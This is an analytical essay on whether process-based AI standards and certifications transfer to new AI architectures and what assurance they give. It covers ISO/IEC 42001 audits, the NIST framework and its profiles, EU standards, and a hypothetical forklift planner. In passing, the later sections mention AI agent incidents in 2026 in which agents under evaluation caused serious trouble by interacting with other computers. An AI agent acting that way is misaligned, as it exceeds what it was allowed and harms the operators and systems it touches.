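# Process-based AI standards and audits: whether they carry over to new AI architectures and what assurance they give

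## Rules for developers, tests for systems, and the argument for transfer

Process-based AI standards set out how an organization should develop or use artificial intelligence, including who is responsible for what, how staff assess risks, which records they keep, and when managers review the results. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews an organization uses to run its AI work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a similar, voluntary framework for managing risk. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some large developers to document how they manage severe risks. Outside auditors may then check whether a company does what it has promised.

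Most of this material concerns the developer rather than the inside of the AI system, which looks like an advantage if the technology changes. The most capable systems today are mostly built around large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and many safety tests suit only systems of that sort. If a different architecture (a different way of building AI systems and having them learn) took over, some of those tests would stop making sense, while a duty to assess risks and keep records might carry over unchanged. Whether such duties would carry over is a separate question from how much a company's compliance would then show about the safety of its systems.

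### A hygiene plan and a test of the food

A town that wants safe restaurant food can require every kitchen to keep a hygiene plan. The cook writes down where food could spoil, sets a maximum fridge temperature, logs the reading each morning and notes what staff do when the fridge fails. The town can also send an inspector to take a portion of chicken to a laboratory. The plan covers every dish the kitchen makes, including ones not yet invented, but a kitchen with perfect logs can still serve bad chicken. The laboratory test gives direct evidence about the portion tested, but none about the fish the kitchen will serve tomorrow.

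Food regulators use both process rules and product tests. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how the US Department of Agriculture began requiring hygiene plans from meat and poultry processors in 1996, under a method known as Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each firm charts its production, lists the hazards at each stage, picks the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, and records what it does when a reading exceeds the limit. The firm chooses the limits and methods itself. Until then, inspectors had looked at carcasses and smelled them, which does not detect microbes. Laboratory tests do, but meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. The Department therefore made the plan its main instrument and added limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* in sampled products.

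AI governance has the same two tools. A process standard is like the hygiene plan, and a technical check is like the laboratory test. Technical checks include evaluating what a system can do, trying to make it break out of a sealed computing environment, and examining its internals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes an approach centred on the model, in which developers test it, put safeguards on its inputs and outputs, and limit access to its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).

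An organization achieves conformity when it meets the written requirements of a standard. In certification, a certification body, often a private firm that the organization pays, examines the organization and attests that it conforms. In accreditation, an accreditation body attests that the certification body is competent to do the examining. Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about safety or security is true. A kitchen's certificate is evidence that it conforms to a hygiene standard, but how much assurance it gives that the chicken is safe depends on how well the kitchen's plan fits the real hazards and how closely the cook follows it.

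Private certifiers can specialize, and they add to the few inspectors a government can afford. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that a certifier has reason to please its client, if only by being slightly more lenient than a public inspector. The government then has to watch both the firm and the certifier.

### When it makes sense to regulate management

Coglianese and Lazer give the general theory behind process duties. A regulator can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its output appears. Technology-based rules fix what the firm does, such as which filter it puts on a chimney, while performance-based rules fix the result, such as how much smoke comes out. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage and requires firms to study their own risks, write their own internal rules, and usually follow them.

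In their analysis, which of these a government should choose depends on how easily the output society cares about can be measured and how alike the regulated firms are. If the output is easy to measure, a performance rule will do. They count a sector as homogeneous only if most firms operate in similar ways and their technology stays fairly stable. In such a sector, the regulator can find a good technical method and prescribe it. Where the output is hard to measure and firms differ or their technology keeps changing, neither kind of rule works well, and the case for regulating management is strongest. Firms know their own equipment better than any inspector, so the law requires them to work out how to address the problem.

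Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this argument to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. AI systems vary in their design, training data and uses, and all of these change quickly, so fixed design rules go out of date. Uniform performance tests are difficult for general-purpose models because no one can list their uses in advance. Coglianese and Crum would rather have each firm run a continuing cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting, open to outside inspection, though they write that good results are "never guaranteed".

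The reason is partly incentives, which Coglianese and Lazer describe with a small decision model. A firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost *C*. Only after planning does it learn *M*, its net payoff from carrying out the plan. Without penalties, the firm plans if its expected payoff, *E(M)*, exceeds *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* is positive. When both conditions hold, a voluntary standard is enough. They think the most common case is that *E(M)* is less than *C* and *M* is negative. Then a process duty works only if the state can detect and punish both failing to plan and failing to carry out the plan. But if the state can force a firm to act on whatever its planning reveals, the firm has a reason to search less thoroughly or hide what it finds.

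### The argument for transfer

Nothing in this theory is specific to language models, and it treats changing technology as a reason to choose process duties. From there it is a short step to the expectation that such duties will outlast the present generation of AI. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. The architecture of the most capable AI systems may change.
2. Process duties name organizations and activities, such as assessing risks, keeping records and reviewing incidents. They do not name the internals of a model.
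3. If a duty does not name the internals of a model, it still applies, and developers can still carry it out, when those internals change.
4. Process duties therefore transfer to new architectures.

A mild version of such a change happened recently, and it bears on the first premise because it shows how rules can miss a new technique. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) examines rules whose drafters assumed that AI would improve mainly through ever larger pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. American export controls on advanced chips rest on a similar belief about what progress requires. Developers then found that they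 could also improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers a question, and this extra computing does not obviously count as training. Caputo was writing in early 2025, amid press reports that larger pretraining runs had disappointed, and acknowledged that others disputed those reports. Whether or not the reports were right, a law can impose duties that would suit any kind of AI and still fail to apply them because the condition that triggers them describes only one technique.

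Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose to solve this problem by attaching the duties to the company. Their example of the problem is SB 1047, a Californian bill whose threshold was also 10^26 operations and which the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini outdid many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any developer that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, and legislators find them easier to follow. Some serious risks, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff, also have nothing to do with a model's properties.

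Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach also suits systems that keep changing. A law that requires a disclosure for each new model has to define "new", which is hard when developers constantly adjust and recombine their existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or deploys, so the law would not need to define where one model ends and the next begins.

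The second premise is weaker than it first looks, because it is a claim about wording and has to be checked text by text. Even the sample statute in their paper defines the relevant research as work on advanced models, "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures". The word "particularly" leaves some room, and the definition extends to data other than language, but a developer with a quite different design could still argue that it falls outside the definition. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues for a national register of advanced models and presents it as a process-based reform. Yet the proposed entries would include the computing power and data used in training and the number of parameters, which suit today's neural networks but might describe a successor poorly.

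The companies that a duty needs to cover can also change. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for the biggest spenders would miss dangerous systems from smaller firms if powerful capabilities spread widely. Caputo expects that a shift away from pretraining could bring more companies to the frontier, which would strain regulators used to overseeing only a handful. If a new architecture were cheap to train, the duties could therefore stay the same but apply to the wrong companies.

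The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which conflates whether a duty still applies with whether a developer can still perform it. A duty to evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before release applies to any architecture, but performing it requires a test that works on the system in question. If no such test exists, the developer can write an evaluation report with very little in it. Coglianese and Crum give an example that shows how much of a process duty's value can depend on a technical check. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona at night. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing after dark. The review would have helped by prompting a test, which someone would have needed to know how to run.

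Some technical checks transfer well to new architectures. Coglianese and Crum note that regulators could hold an AI-assisted braking system to the same standard test as any other brakes. The test measures whether the car stops in time, regardless of what computes the braking force. The checks most at risk from a change of architecture are those that depend on how a system takes in questions or represents information, and those meant for general-purpose systems whose uses nobody can list.

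### The objection from measurement

Management-based regulation is most attractive where outputs are hard to measure, but that difficulty also makes it hard to know whether the management is any good. Coglianese and Lazer raise this objection themselves at the end of their article, where they say that the conditions in which other kinds of rule fail also make it harder for government to judge what good management consists of.

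Their evidence comes from food safety. The Food and Drug Administration managed to inspect fish processors only once a year, and in about half of the inspections the production line under review was not running, so inspectors read the paperwork instead. The Department of Agriculture kept staff in every meat and poultry plant, but those staff could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. When the Department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of these the plant's analysis of its own hazards was incomplete. Hazards are easiest for a firm to leave out when only its own experts can spot them.

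Food regulators could check the plans against bacteria counts and illness statistics. AI regulators have less evidence to use. Hadfield observes that outsiders can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and predict its behaviour from published science. They cannot do this with the most advanced AI models, whose workings even their makers do not fully understand, and most of what governments know about these models is what companies choose to disclose. A change of architecture would probably make things worse for a while, because the tests researchers had developed for the old systems would be less useful for the new ones.

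Process duties can still be useful despite these problems. Coglianese and Lazer answer that they need not be perfect where the alternatives are no better, and regulators can combine them with technical limits, as the Department of Agriculture did with its bacteria tests. The drawback of combining them is that detailed duties, though easier for inspectors to enforce than vague ones, leave firms less room to adapt. For AI, this suggests that a standard that specifies developers' tests more precisely can give more assurance about present systems, but those parts are more likely to need rewriting for the next architecture.

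### A hypothetical system

A useful test case for the argument is a hypothetical AI system, not a language model, that learns from video and other sensors to predict how its surroundings will change, uses those predictions to plan its actions, and keeps learning after its developer has released it. Each part of this system resembles real research. In model-based reinforcement learning, agents such as the Dreamer series learn a model of their environment and practise inside it. Meta's V-JEPA models learn by predicting missing parts of video. Continual learning is the study of how a system can keep acquiring skills without losing old ones.

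A test made of written questions would be of little use for this system, which might not read or write. Because the system keeps learning, it may also behave differently after some months in a warehouse or on a road than it did when it was evaluated at release. But its developer would still have managers, budgets, records and staff, and could still hold a certificate.

Two questions follow for any standard, law or audit that governs how developers work. The first is whether its duties transfer, meaning that they would still apply to the developer of the test-case system and that the developer could still carry them out. The second is whether complying with those duties would reveal the danger if the system were dangerous.

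## ISO/IEC 42001: what a certified AI management system shows

The developer of the test-case system could seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it as the first international standard to specify requirements for an AI management system. Any organization that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it. Certificate holders include Bahrain's Council of Representatives (SGS, *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001*, 2026) and Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable AI models in the world. A reader can therefore learn very little from the certificate alone about what AI an organization runs or how much harm that AI could do.

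### What the standard requires

The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same outline as ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security. Suppose the developer of the test-case system sells it to warehouses to drive forklifts. Under Clause 4, the company identifies who has a stake in its AI work, such as customers, warehouse staff and safety regulators, and decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Clause 5 requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, including risk assessment. Under Clause 7, the company provides money, competent staff and up-to-date documents, and under Clause 8 it carries out its plans. Clause 9 requires it to measure how well the management system works, audit itself and report the results to senior managers. When something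 goes wrong, Clause 10 requires it to look for the cause, correct it and check that the correction worked. Coglianese and Crum recommend this cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting for AI.

Clause 6 requires two assessments. In the risk assessment, the company identifies what could go wrong with its AI work, estimates how likely and serious each problem is, and compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. In the AI system impact assessment, it considers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. An AI-driven forklift that brakes too often might rank high in the risk assessment, because customers would cancel their contracts, but low in the impact assessment. One that films workers all day might rank high in the impact assessment even if it sells well.

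The company then chooses controls, which are measures to deal with the risks it has found. Annex A of the standard has a reference list of 38 controls under nine objectives, which cover AI policies, internal organization, resources, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for users and others, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. According to Dhiman, Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls, and Annex C lists AI-specific sources of risk, such as model drift (a decline in performance as conditions change) and a lack of explainability.

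A company does not have to apply all 38 controls. It compares its own choice with Annex A and writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and omission. A hospital that buys all its AI might leave out some controls on development. This flexibility lets both parliaments and developers use the standard, but it also means that auditors may have checked two certified companies against different lists. The companies may also have set different limits on acceptable risk. Dhiman points out that the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or law. An auditor can object if the forklift company has no criteria for acceptable risk or ignores the ones it has, but the standard sets no limit on how often a forklift may hit a shelf.

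### From audit to certificate

Certification begins with a scope statement, which defines the activities, products or sites that the management system covers. For example, a Danish company's certificate, published by Auditdata (2026), covers the use of AI to support software development, operation and improvement, along with AI in consulting and internal processes. The certificate cites version 2 of the company's Statement of Applicability and gives 9 April 2027 as the latest date for the next audit. It also carries the notice that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

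The certification body then audits in two stages, which KPMG (2026) summarizes as a documentation audit followed by an implementation audit. In stage 1 the auditors read the forklift company's policy, risk assessment and Statement of Applicability to see whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2 they interview staff and look for evidence that people do what the documents require. If the auditors find a serious nonconformity, the company must correct it before it can get the certificate. Salesforce's own certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a renewal audit at the end, according to its web page *ISO 42001:2023*.

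Auditors look at a sample of records. If the forklift company approved 200 software updates in a year, an auditor might pull ten of them and check that each has a test report and a signature. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires the audit team to tell the client at the closing meeting that its evidence comes from a sample and so carries some uncertainty. Sampling works fairly well for checking whether a company routinely follows a procedure, but it is much less suited to finding a single update that made the forklift misjudge distances, especially if the records for that update are in order.

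The auditors also need to know enough about AI to recognize a bad test report. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 with requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) says the standard is meant to ensure that these certifiers have the competence and rigour to assess organizations that develop, deploy or offer AI. Accreditation bodies can hold certifiers to the requirements, and India's accreditation body, NABCB, has turned them into a form for its reviewers. Its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) includes basic points such as whether the certifier is a legal entity that can answer for its decisions and has an enforceable contract with each client.

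ISO/IEC 42006 makes only a limited claim about what the certificate means. Its scope, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), classes certification as third-party conformity assessment and offers customers information and confidence about how the certifier granted the certificate. That confidence concerns the certifier's work and, through it, the organization's conformity. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies the same limit in its rules on logos, under which a company may not put a management-system mark on a product or use it to suggest that the product itself conforms.

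### The forklift system under six controls

Whether ISO/IEC 42001 would apply to the test-case system depends first on the standard's wording. It takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, which defines an AI system by its outputs, such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, and by the human-defined objectives they serve. A forklift planner that produces forecasts and decisions fits this definition as well as a chatbot does. The definition sets no threshold for computing power and does not require text as input. The standard's duties therefore apply, and the remaining question is how the company would carry them out.

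The controls on impact assessment carry over most easily because they concern effects on people. The company must have a process for assessing effects on both individuals and society, and must keep the results. If a forklift breaks a warehouse worker's leg, the injury is the same whatever kind of system predicted the forklift's path. Deciding when to repeat the assessment is harder. The standard calls for assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, but the test-case system changes a little every day. The company would have to decide for itself how much learning amounts to a significant change, and measure it.

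Verification and validation depend much more on the technology. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. The control requires the company to define and document its methods and the criteria for using them, so the test plan, the pass mark and the report carry over, but the company has to supply the tests. For the forklift, these might simulate people stepping out from behind pallets, then repeat the scenario with dummies on a closed floor. The tests would also have to check for a fault typical of systems that plan with a learned model, in which the planner rates an action highly only because the model's prediction is wrong. The company would also need reason to believe that a test result from March still holds in June, after three more months of learning.

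The standard requires the company to record where its data came from, define what counts as good quality and document how it prepares the data. A language-model developer might meet these requirements by recording its sources, removing duplicates and filtering out offensive text. The forklift company would need to calibrate cameras, align video with readings from other sensors, and check that the footage contains enough rare events, such as spills and falling boxes. After release, new data arrives from customers' warehouses each day, so there is no finished dataset to approve. The company would have to write a rule that keeps footage from a broken camera out of the learning process.

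The control on operation and monitoring requires the company to decide what ongoing monitoring, repairs, updates and support the system needs. People can be on call, read the alerts and have authority to stop the machine whatever the architecture, but the choice of alerts depends on it. One option is to compare what the system predicted a second ago with its current sensor readings, and to slow the forklift when the difference grows. This would still miss some dangers, because a system could correctly predict that it was about to run over a hand and have learned nothing that made it stop.

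Event logs illustrate the same division. The company has to decide when the system should keep logs, but it must keep them at least while the system is in use. Investigators of a chatbot incident can usually read the conversation. For the forklift, they would need the sensor readings, the futures it predicted, the plan it chose and the exact state of its learned parameters at that moment, which will have changed by the next day. An auditor might accept a log of times and error codes even though an investigator could not reconstruct the accident from it.

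Supplier controls require the company to settle who is responsible for what and to check that the products and services it buys suit its own approach to AI. Contracts and supplier reviews will exist under any architecture. But if the company buys the part of the system that recognizes people, it needs evidence about how that part performs in poor light and whether the supplier may update it without notice. The auditor can ask whether the company requested this evidence, but judging it requires someone who knows how to test that kind of component.

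In all six cases the managerial duty transfers, but the technical content has to come from the company's own engineers or a more specialized standard. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) show on a small scale what this content can add. They rebuilt a facial emotion recognition system from an art installation and assessed it with a catalogue from the German research organization Fraunhofer, which, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, sets detailed criteria for the AI application itself. The first assessment found that the data did not cover race and age well enough to test fairness. Technical testing then found further problems with documentation, test procedures and the consistency of the model's performance. Because they assessed their own system and covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, the exercise is a demonstration and does not measure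 how much paper audits miss. A technical catalogue also has to be written for a particular kind of system, since the forklift company could not use a test of accuracy across faces to assess its planner.

### Adding a technical diagnosis to the audit

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) aims to get more technical information out of audits of AI systems that act on the physical world, such as robots and self-driving cars. It addresses the problem that nonconformities are listed by clause of the standard, which does not show where in the system a weakness lies. For example, a finding under the clause on operational control could concern the cameras, the planning software or the people who supervise the vehicle.

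The method divides Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 audit questions. For each question, an assessor records the evidence, and 26 rules determine whether the organization conforms. The method then adds further analysis without changing that verdict. The assessor attributes the finding to governance or to one of seven layers of the system: physical movement, sensing, data processing, communication, decision-making, task execution and human supervision. The assessor also scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five qualities: how traceable it is, how well staff have put it into operation, whether anyone monitors it, whether it improves, and how well it connects with other layers. The software uses these scores and the severity of a possible failure to set a target maturity level and recommend an action.

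Surve and colleagues tried the method on Meridian Robotics, a robot company they invented, with policies, registers and conflicting records. Meridian had a sound emergency stop and well-tested braking distances, but no one monitored how its AI models performed in use, and its management system did not cover the communication network that carried stop commands. Of the 159 findings, 143 (89.9%) were conforming. Only 49 of those (34.3%) reached the category they call high assurance, which requires an average score of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and connection with other layers. A fully conforming practice that scored 2, 2 and 1 would average about 1.7 and fall in the middle category. When they changed the thresholds and the averaging method, the high-assurance share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

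These percentages don't estimate how real companies would score, because Surve and colleagues wrote Meridian's records, chose the scoring rules and did the coding. A low score means that the records contain little evidence of monitoring or improvement; it isn't evidence that a safeguard fails. Surve and colleagues also attributed 127 of the 159 questions to governance and only 32 to a layer of the machine. The split would change somewhat with a different company or assessor, but it fits the impression that most of ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organization and would need no rewriting for a new architecture.

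They also applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Its software had lost track of her position and moved the car when it should have stayed still, and remote staff could not step in before the manoeuvre ended. Investigators also criticized how Cruise communicated with regulators afterwards.

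From the public record, Surve and colleagues could answer 51 of the 159 questions. Fifty of the answers were nonconformities, as expected, since accident reports describe failures and seldom mention what a company did properly. The exercise is useful because it separates findings that an ordinary audit would list with the same severity. For example, poor disclosure to the authorities and the decision to pull over are both major nonconformities. The method traces the poor disclosure to governance, which calls for better review and reporting. It attributes the decision to pull over to the control software, which calls for tests of how the vehicle behaves after a collision. Other findings concern the cameras and sensors, and the time and authority that remote staff had to intervene.

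Because the same public reports supplied both the evidence and the interpretation, the exercise cannot show that the method would have found the danger before the accident. Surve and colleagues say they have not tested whether independent assessors would agree, and that their method identifies where penetration tests, controller validation or other technical work should follow. The seven layers suit a vehicle whose makers divided it into sensing, estimation and control. If the test-case system learned to go from video to action with no clear boundary between these, an assessor could not say which layer a bad decision came from.

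### Who holds a certificate, and for what

ISO's annual survey is the usual source for how widely organizations use its management standards, but it does not yet give a figure for ISO/IEC 42001. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's reproduction of the results, covers 16 other standards, including ISO 9001 with 1,474,118 certificates and ISO/IEC 27001 with 96,709. From 2025 onwards, ISO compiles the survey from a global database to which accredited certifiers upload their certificates. This should make a count for ISO/IEC 42001 possible, though it would leave out unaccredited certificates and any that certifiers had not uploaded.

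Anthropic announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and called itself one of the first frontier AI labs to have one. The certifier was Schellman Compliance, a private firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. In its *ISO business policy*, Schellman promises independence from its clients and describes an impartiality committee that oversees its certification work. Anthropic (2025) described the certificate as independent validation that the company has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) still listed the certificate on its transparency pages as a method of risk assessment, alongside model evaluations, tests by outside experts and threat modelling.

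Neither of these pages gives the certificate's scope. The announcement refers readers to the company's trust portal for the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the standard and a date, 21 October 2025, but not the scope or the certifier. The closest thing to a public description of the scope is a help page where Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials of its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface through which other companies use its models. The page refers users of Anthropic's consumer products to a separate article.

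Readers cannot tell from a help page about products what the auditors examined. The certificate might cover the whole company, including how it trains models, how its own staff use them and how it runs dangerous-capability evaluations, or it might cover only the management of AI in services sold to businesses. The difference matters because the AI agent incidents of 2026 arose mainly in evaluations and training, before any customer was involved. A scope statement of two or three lines, like Auditdata's, might clear up much of this. Readers would also need the Statement of Applicability to learn which controls Anthropic left out, and the audit report to learn what the auditors sampled.

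It is unclear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which products each of its audit programmes covers. The columns for business products cover ISO/IEC 27001, the related privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701, and SOC 2, an American type of audit report on security controls. ISO/IEC 42001 does not appear on the page. This is weak evidence that OpenAI lacks the certificate, because the page also omits ISO/IEC 27017 and 27018, two standards for cloud services, and OpenAI claims certification to both on its *Trust Portal*.

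Third-party trackers have added to the confusion. StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026) marks the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as "Verified" on 10 June 2026 and cites OpenAI's trust portal as its source, but the portal's introductory text names four other ISO standards and not 42001. StackPosture gives no certificate number, certifier or scope. Its change history records that it had linked OpenAI's entry to a list belonging to another company, Datadog, and had to remove the link. On this evidence, OpenAI has not publicly established that it holds the certificate, and a tracker's "Verified" label should not count as proof. With the certifier's name and a certificate number, anyone could check the claim in minutes, since certifiers keep searchable registers such as Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*.

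### The defenders' reply

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly object that much of this criticism treats it as a product certification, when it is a standard for management systems, as its title states. Auditdata's certificate disclaims any authority over product labels, and Surve and colleagues, who want more from audits, agree that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. Certification can still be worth having despite this limit, as a kitchen's hygiene certificate is.

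A technical test is useful only if someone commissions it, reads the result and has the authority to delay a release. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to assign those responsibilities and look for the causes of failures. A company without such arrangements could run excellent tests and ignore the results. Industrial plants already use separate standards for management and technology. Surve and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 27001 governs how a plant manages information security, while IEC 62443 sets technical requirements for the architecture and components of its control systems. On this view, ISO/IEC 42001 is the management standard in a similar pair, and it can sensibly stay the same while engineers rewrite the technical requirements.

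The reply is right about the text of the standard but less convincing about how companies present their certificates. Red Hat announced that Red Hat OpenShift AI, a software product, had achieved ISO 42001 certification, although the standard applies to an organization's management system. In its announcement, Anthropic was more careful about what the certificate covers, but hoped it would further assure the public of the company's "strong commitment to AI safety". A certificate can give some support to a claim about commitment, but a customer who takes it as evidence of what the model will do has gone beyond what the auditors checked. Pairing the management standard with technical standards also works only if the technical standards exist. Engineers have had years to write them for industrial control systems, but the test-case system would have none at first.

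### Why the EU is writing another standard

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. European standards bodies are preparing a separate standard, prEN 18286, specifically for this requirement, even though they have adopted the text of ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard (*AI management standard*, a page from the Estonian standards body EVS).

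Dhiman describes ISO/IEC 42001 as governing an organization's processes, while the Act attaches duties to a particular system that a provider places on the market for a particular purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, but the Act determines which uses are high-risk and what the provider must do about them, including risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A company could run a certified management system with sensible criteria of its own and still fail to meet one of these duties for one of its products. The quality management system that the Act requires must therefore connect the company's procedures to the legal requirements for each high-risk system, including how it will test the system before, during and after development.

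Autischer and colleagues conclude that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 also does not automatically mean compliance with the EU AI Act. The Act gives a presumption of conformity to providers who follow a harmonized standard, so authorities start by assuming that these providers meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonized standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's *Official Journal*. Adoption as a European standard is not enough for this presumption.

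The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible, opened prEN 18286 to public comment in October 2025. In January 2026 Autischer and colleagues reported that the wider set of standards for the Act was late and that work would continue during the year. The EU has meanwhile postponed the duties. Dhiman gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring or recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Following prEN 18286 gives a provider no presumption of conformity until the *Official Journal* lists the finished standard.

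## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: from prediction models to language models to agents

One way to test the argument for transfer is to follow a single process standard as AI changes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, mainly with predictive machine learning in mind, such as systems that score loan applications or flag suspicious payments. Organizations have since applied it to generative models, which produce text and images, and then to agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as web browsers and command lines. If process duties transfer, NIST should have been able to leave most of the framework unchanged.

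This is an imperfect experiment. Most agents today are language models with tools attached, so the step from language models to agents changed what AI systems do more than how they learn. Moving to the forklift planner, which learns from video and sensors, would be a bigger change than either of the two NIST has faced.

### Four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions, which contain 72 short statements of desired outcomes, called subcategories. Govern has 19 subcategories on policies, roles, training and culture, including "Executive leadership of the organization takes responsibility for decisions about risks". Map has 18 on understanding what a system is for and whom it could affect, including "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented". Measure has 22 on testing and monitoring,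 including "The AI system is evaluated regularly for safety risks". Manage has 13 on acting on the results, including "Procedures are followed to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk".

For a bank with a loan-scoring model, Govern would mean naming the executive responsible for the model, and Map would mean identifying which applicants it could treat unfairly. Under Measure, the bank would compare error rates between groups. Under Manage, it would decide whether to correct, restrict or withdraw the model.

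The framework is voluntary, and NIST wanted it to be "universally applicable to any AI technology". NIST also calls it non-prescriptive. Users may pick the subcategories that suit them, and the suggested actions are not a checklist. In one of the firmest passages, NIST tells organizations to safely stop developing and deploying a system when its risks are unacceptable. But each organization sets its own risk tolerance, so it decides which risks are unacceptable, within any limits set by law or its industry.

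Parts of the 2023 text fit predictive models better than generative ones. It describes an AI system's outputs as "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", without mentioning content, and its list of AI-specific risks gives much space to unrepresentative or outdated data, a familiar problem with predictive models. But NIST did consider generative AI. It included generative models among the types of system to identify under Map, and acknowledged that earlier guidance could not confront their risks. It also planned for companion documents called profiles, which adapt the framework to a sector or technology, and gave the use of large language models as a possible subject. The later additions are therefore partly what NIST intended.

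NIST's guidance on which systems to prioritize is partly outdated. It suggested that systems might need less initial attention if they interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data, such as data collected from the physical environment, though it added that they could still affect safety indirectly. In 2026, agents under test caused serious trouble by interacting with other computers. This passage is more specific about technology than most of the framework, which helps explain why it is outdated while the subcategory on executive responsibility is not.

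### The Generative AI Profile

NIST made the first large addition to the framework on 26 July 2024. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle as the Generative AI Profile, describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. According to Dhiman, it suggests more than 200 actions, which NIST linked to the framework's four functions. Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* puts the number in the draft at more than 400.

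About half of the 12 risks mainly concern the content a system produces. They include help with chemical or biological weapons, hateful or abusive material, disinformation and copied work. Another is confabulation, in which a model confidently produces false statements that do harm when users believe them. NIST attributes this to the way generative models approximate the statistical patterns of their training data, which can produce text that is fluent but wrong.

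The forklift planner can also be wrong, but the danger is that it acts on its mistake, whether or not anyone believes it. No risk on the list specifically covers a machine injuring someone by moving. Other entries would carry over reasonably well, including privacy, over-reliance on AI, cyberattacks on the system, and poorly vetted components from suppliers. The company could start from the profile, but it would have to add physical injury, its most important risk.

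The working group behind the profile concentrated on governance, tracing where content came from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. NIST also left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems because it wanted to work from existing evidence. This made the profile more credible in 2024, but it meant that guidance on a new danger would have to wait until there was evidence of it.

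### Guidance for agents

NIST has since circulated draft guidance on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The second version, NIST AI 800-1, has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. NIST's January slides (2026) describe a cybersecurity profile for AI and separate sets of security controls for different types of system, including predictive models and agents. On 7 April, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Dhiman also mentions proposals from outside NIST for an agent profile.

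Work on agents sped up during 2026. In January, NIST asked industry for advice on securing them (Collins, 2026, *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*), and in February it began an initiative on secure and interoperable agents. On 1 May, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from four other countries published guidance for organizations adopting agents (CISA, 2026, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*).

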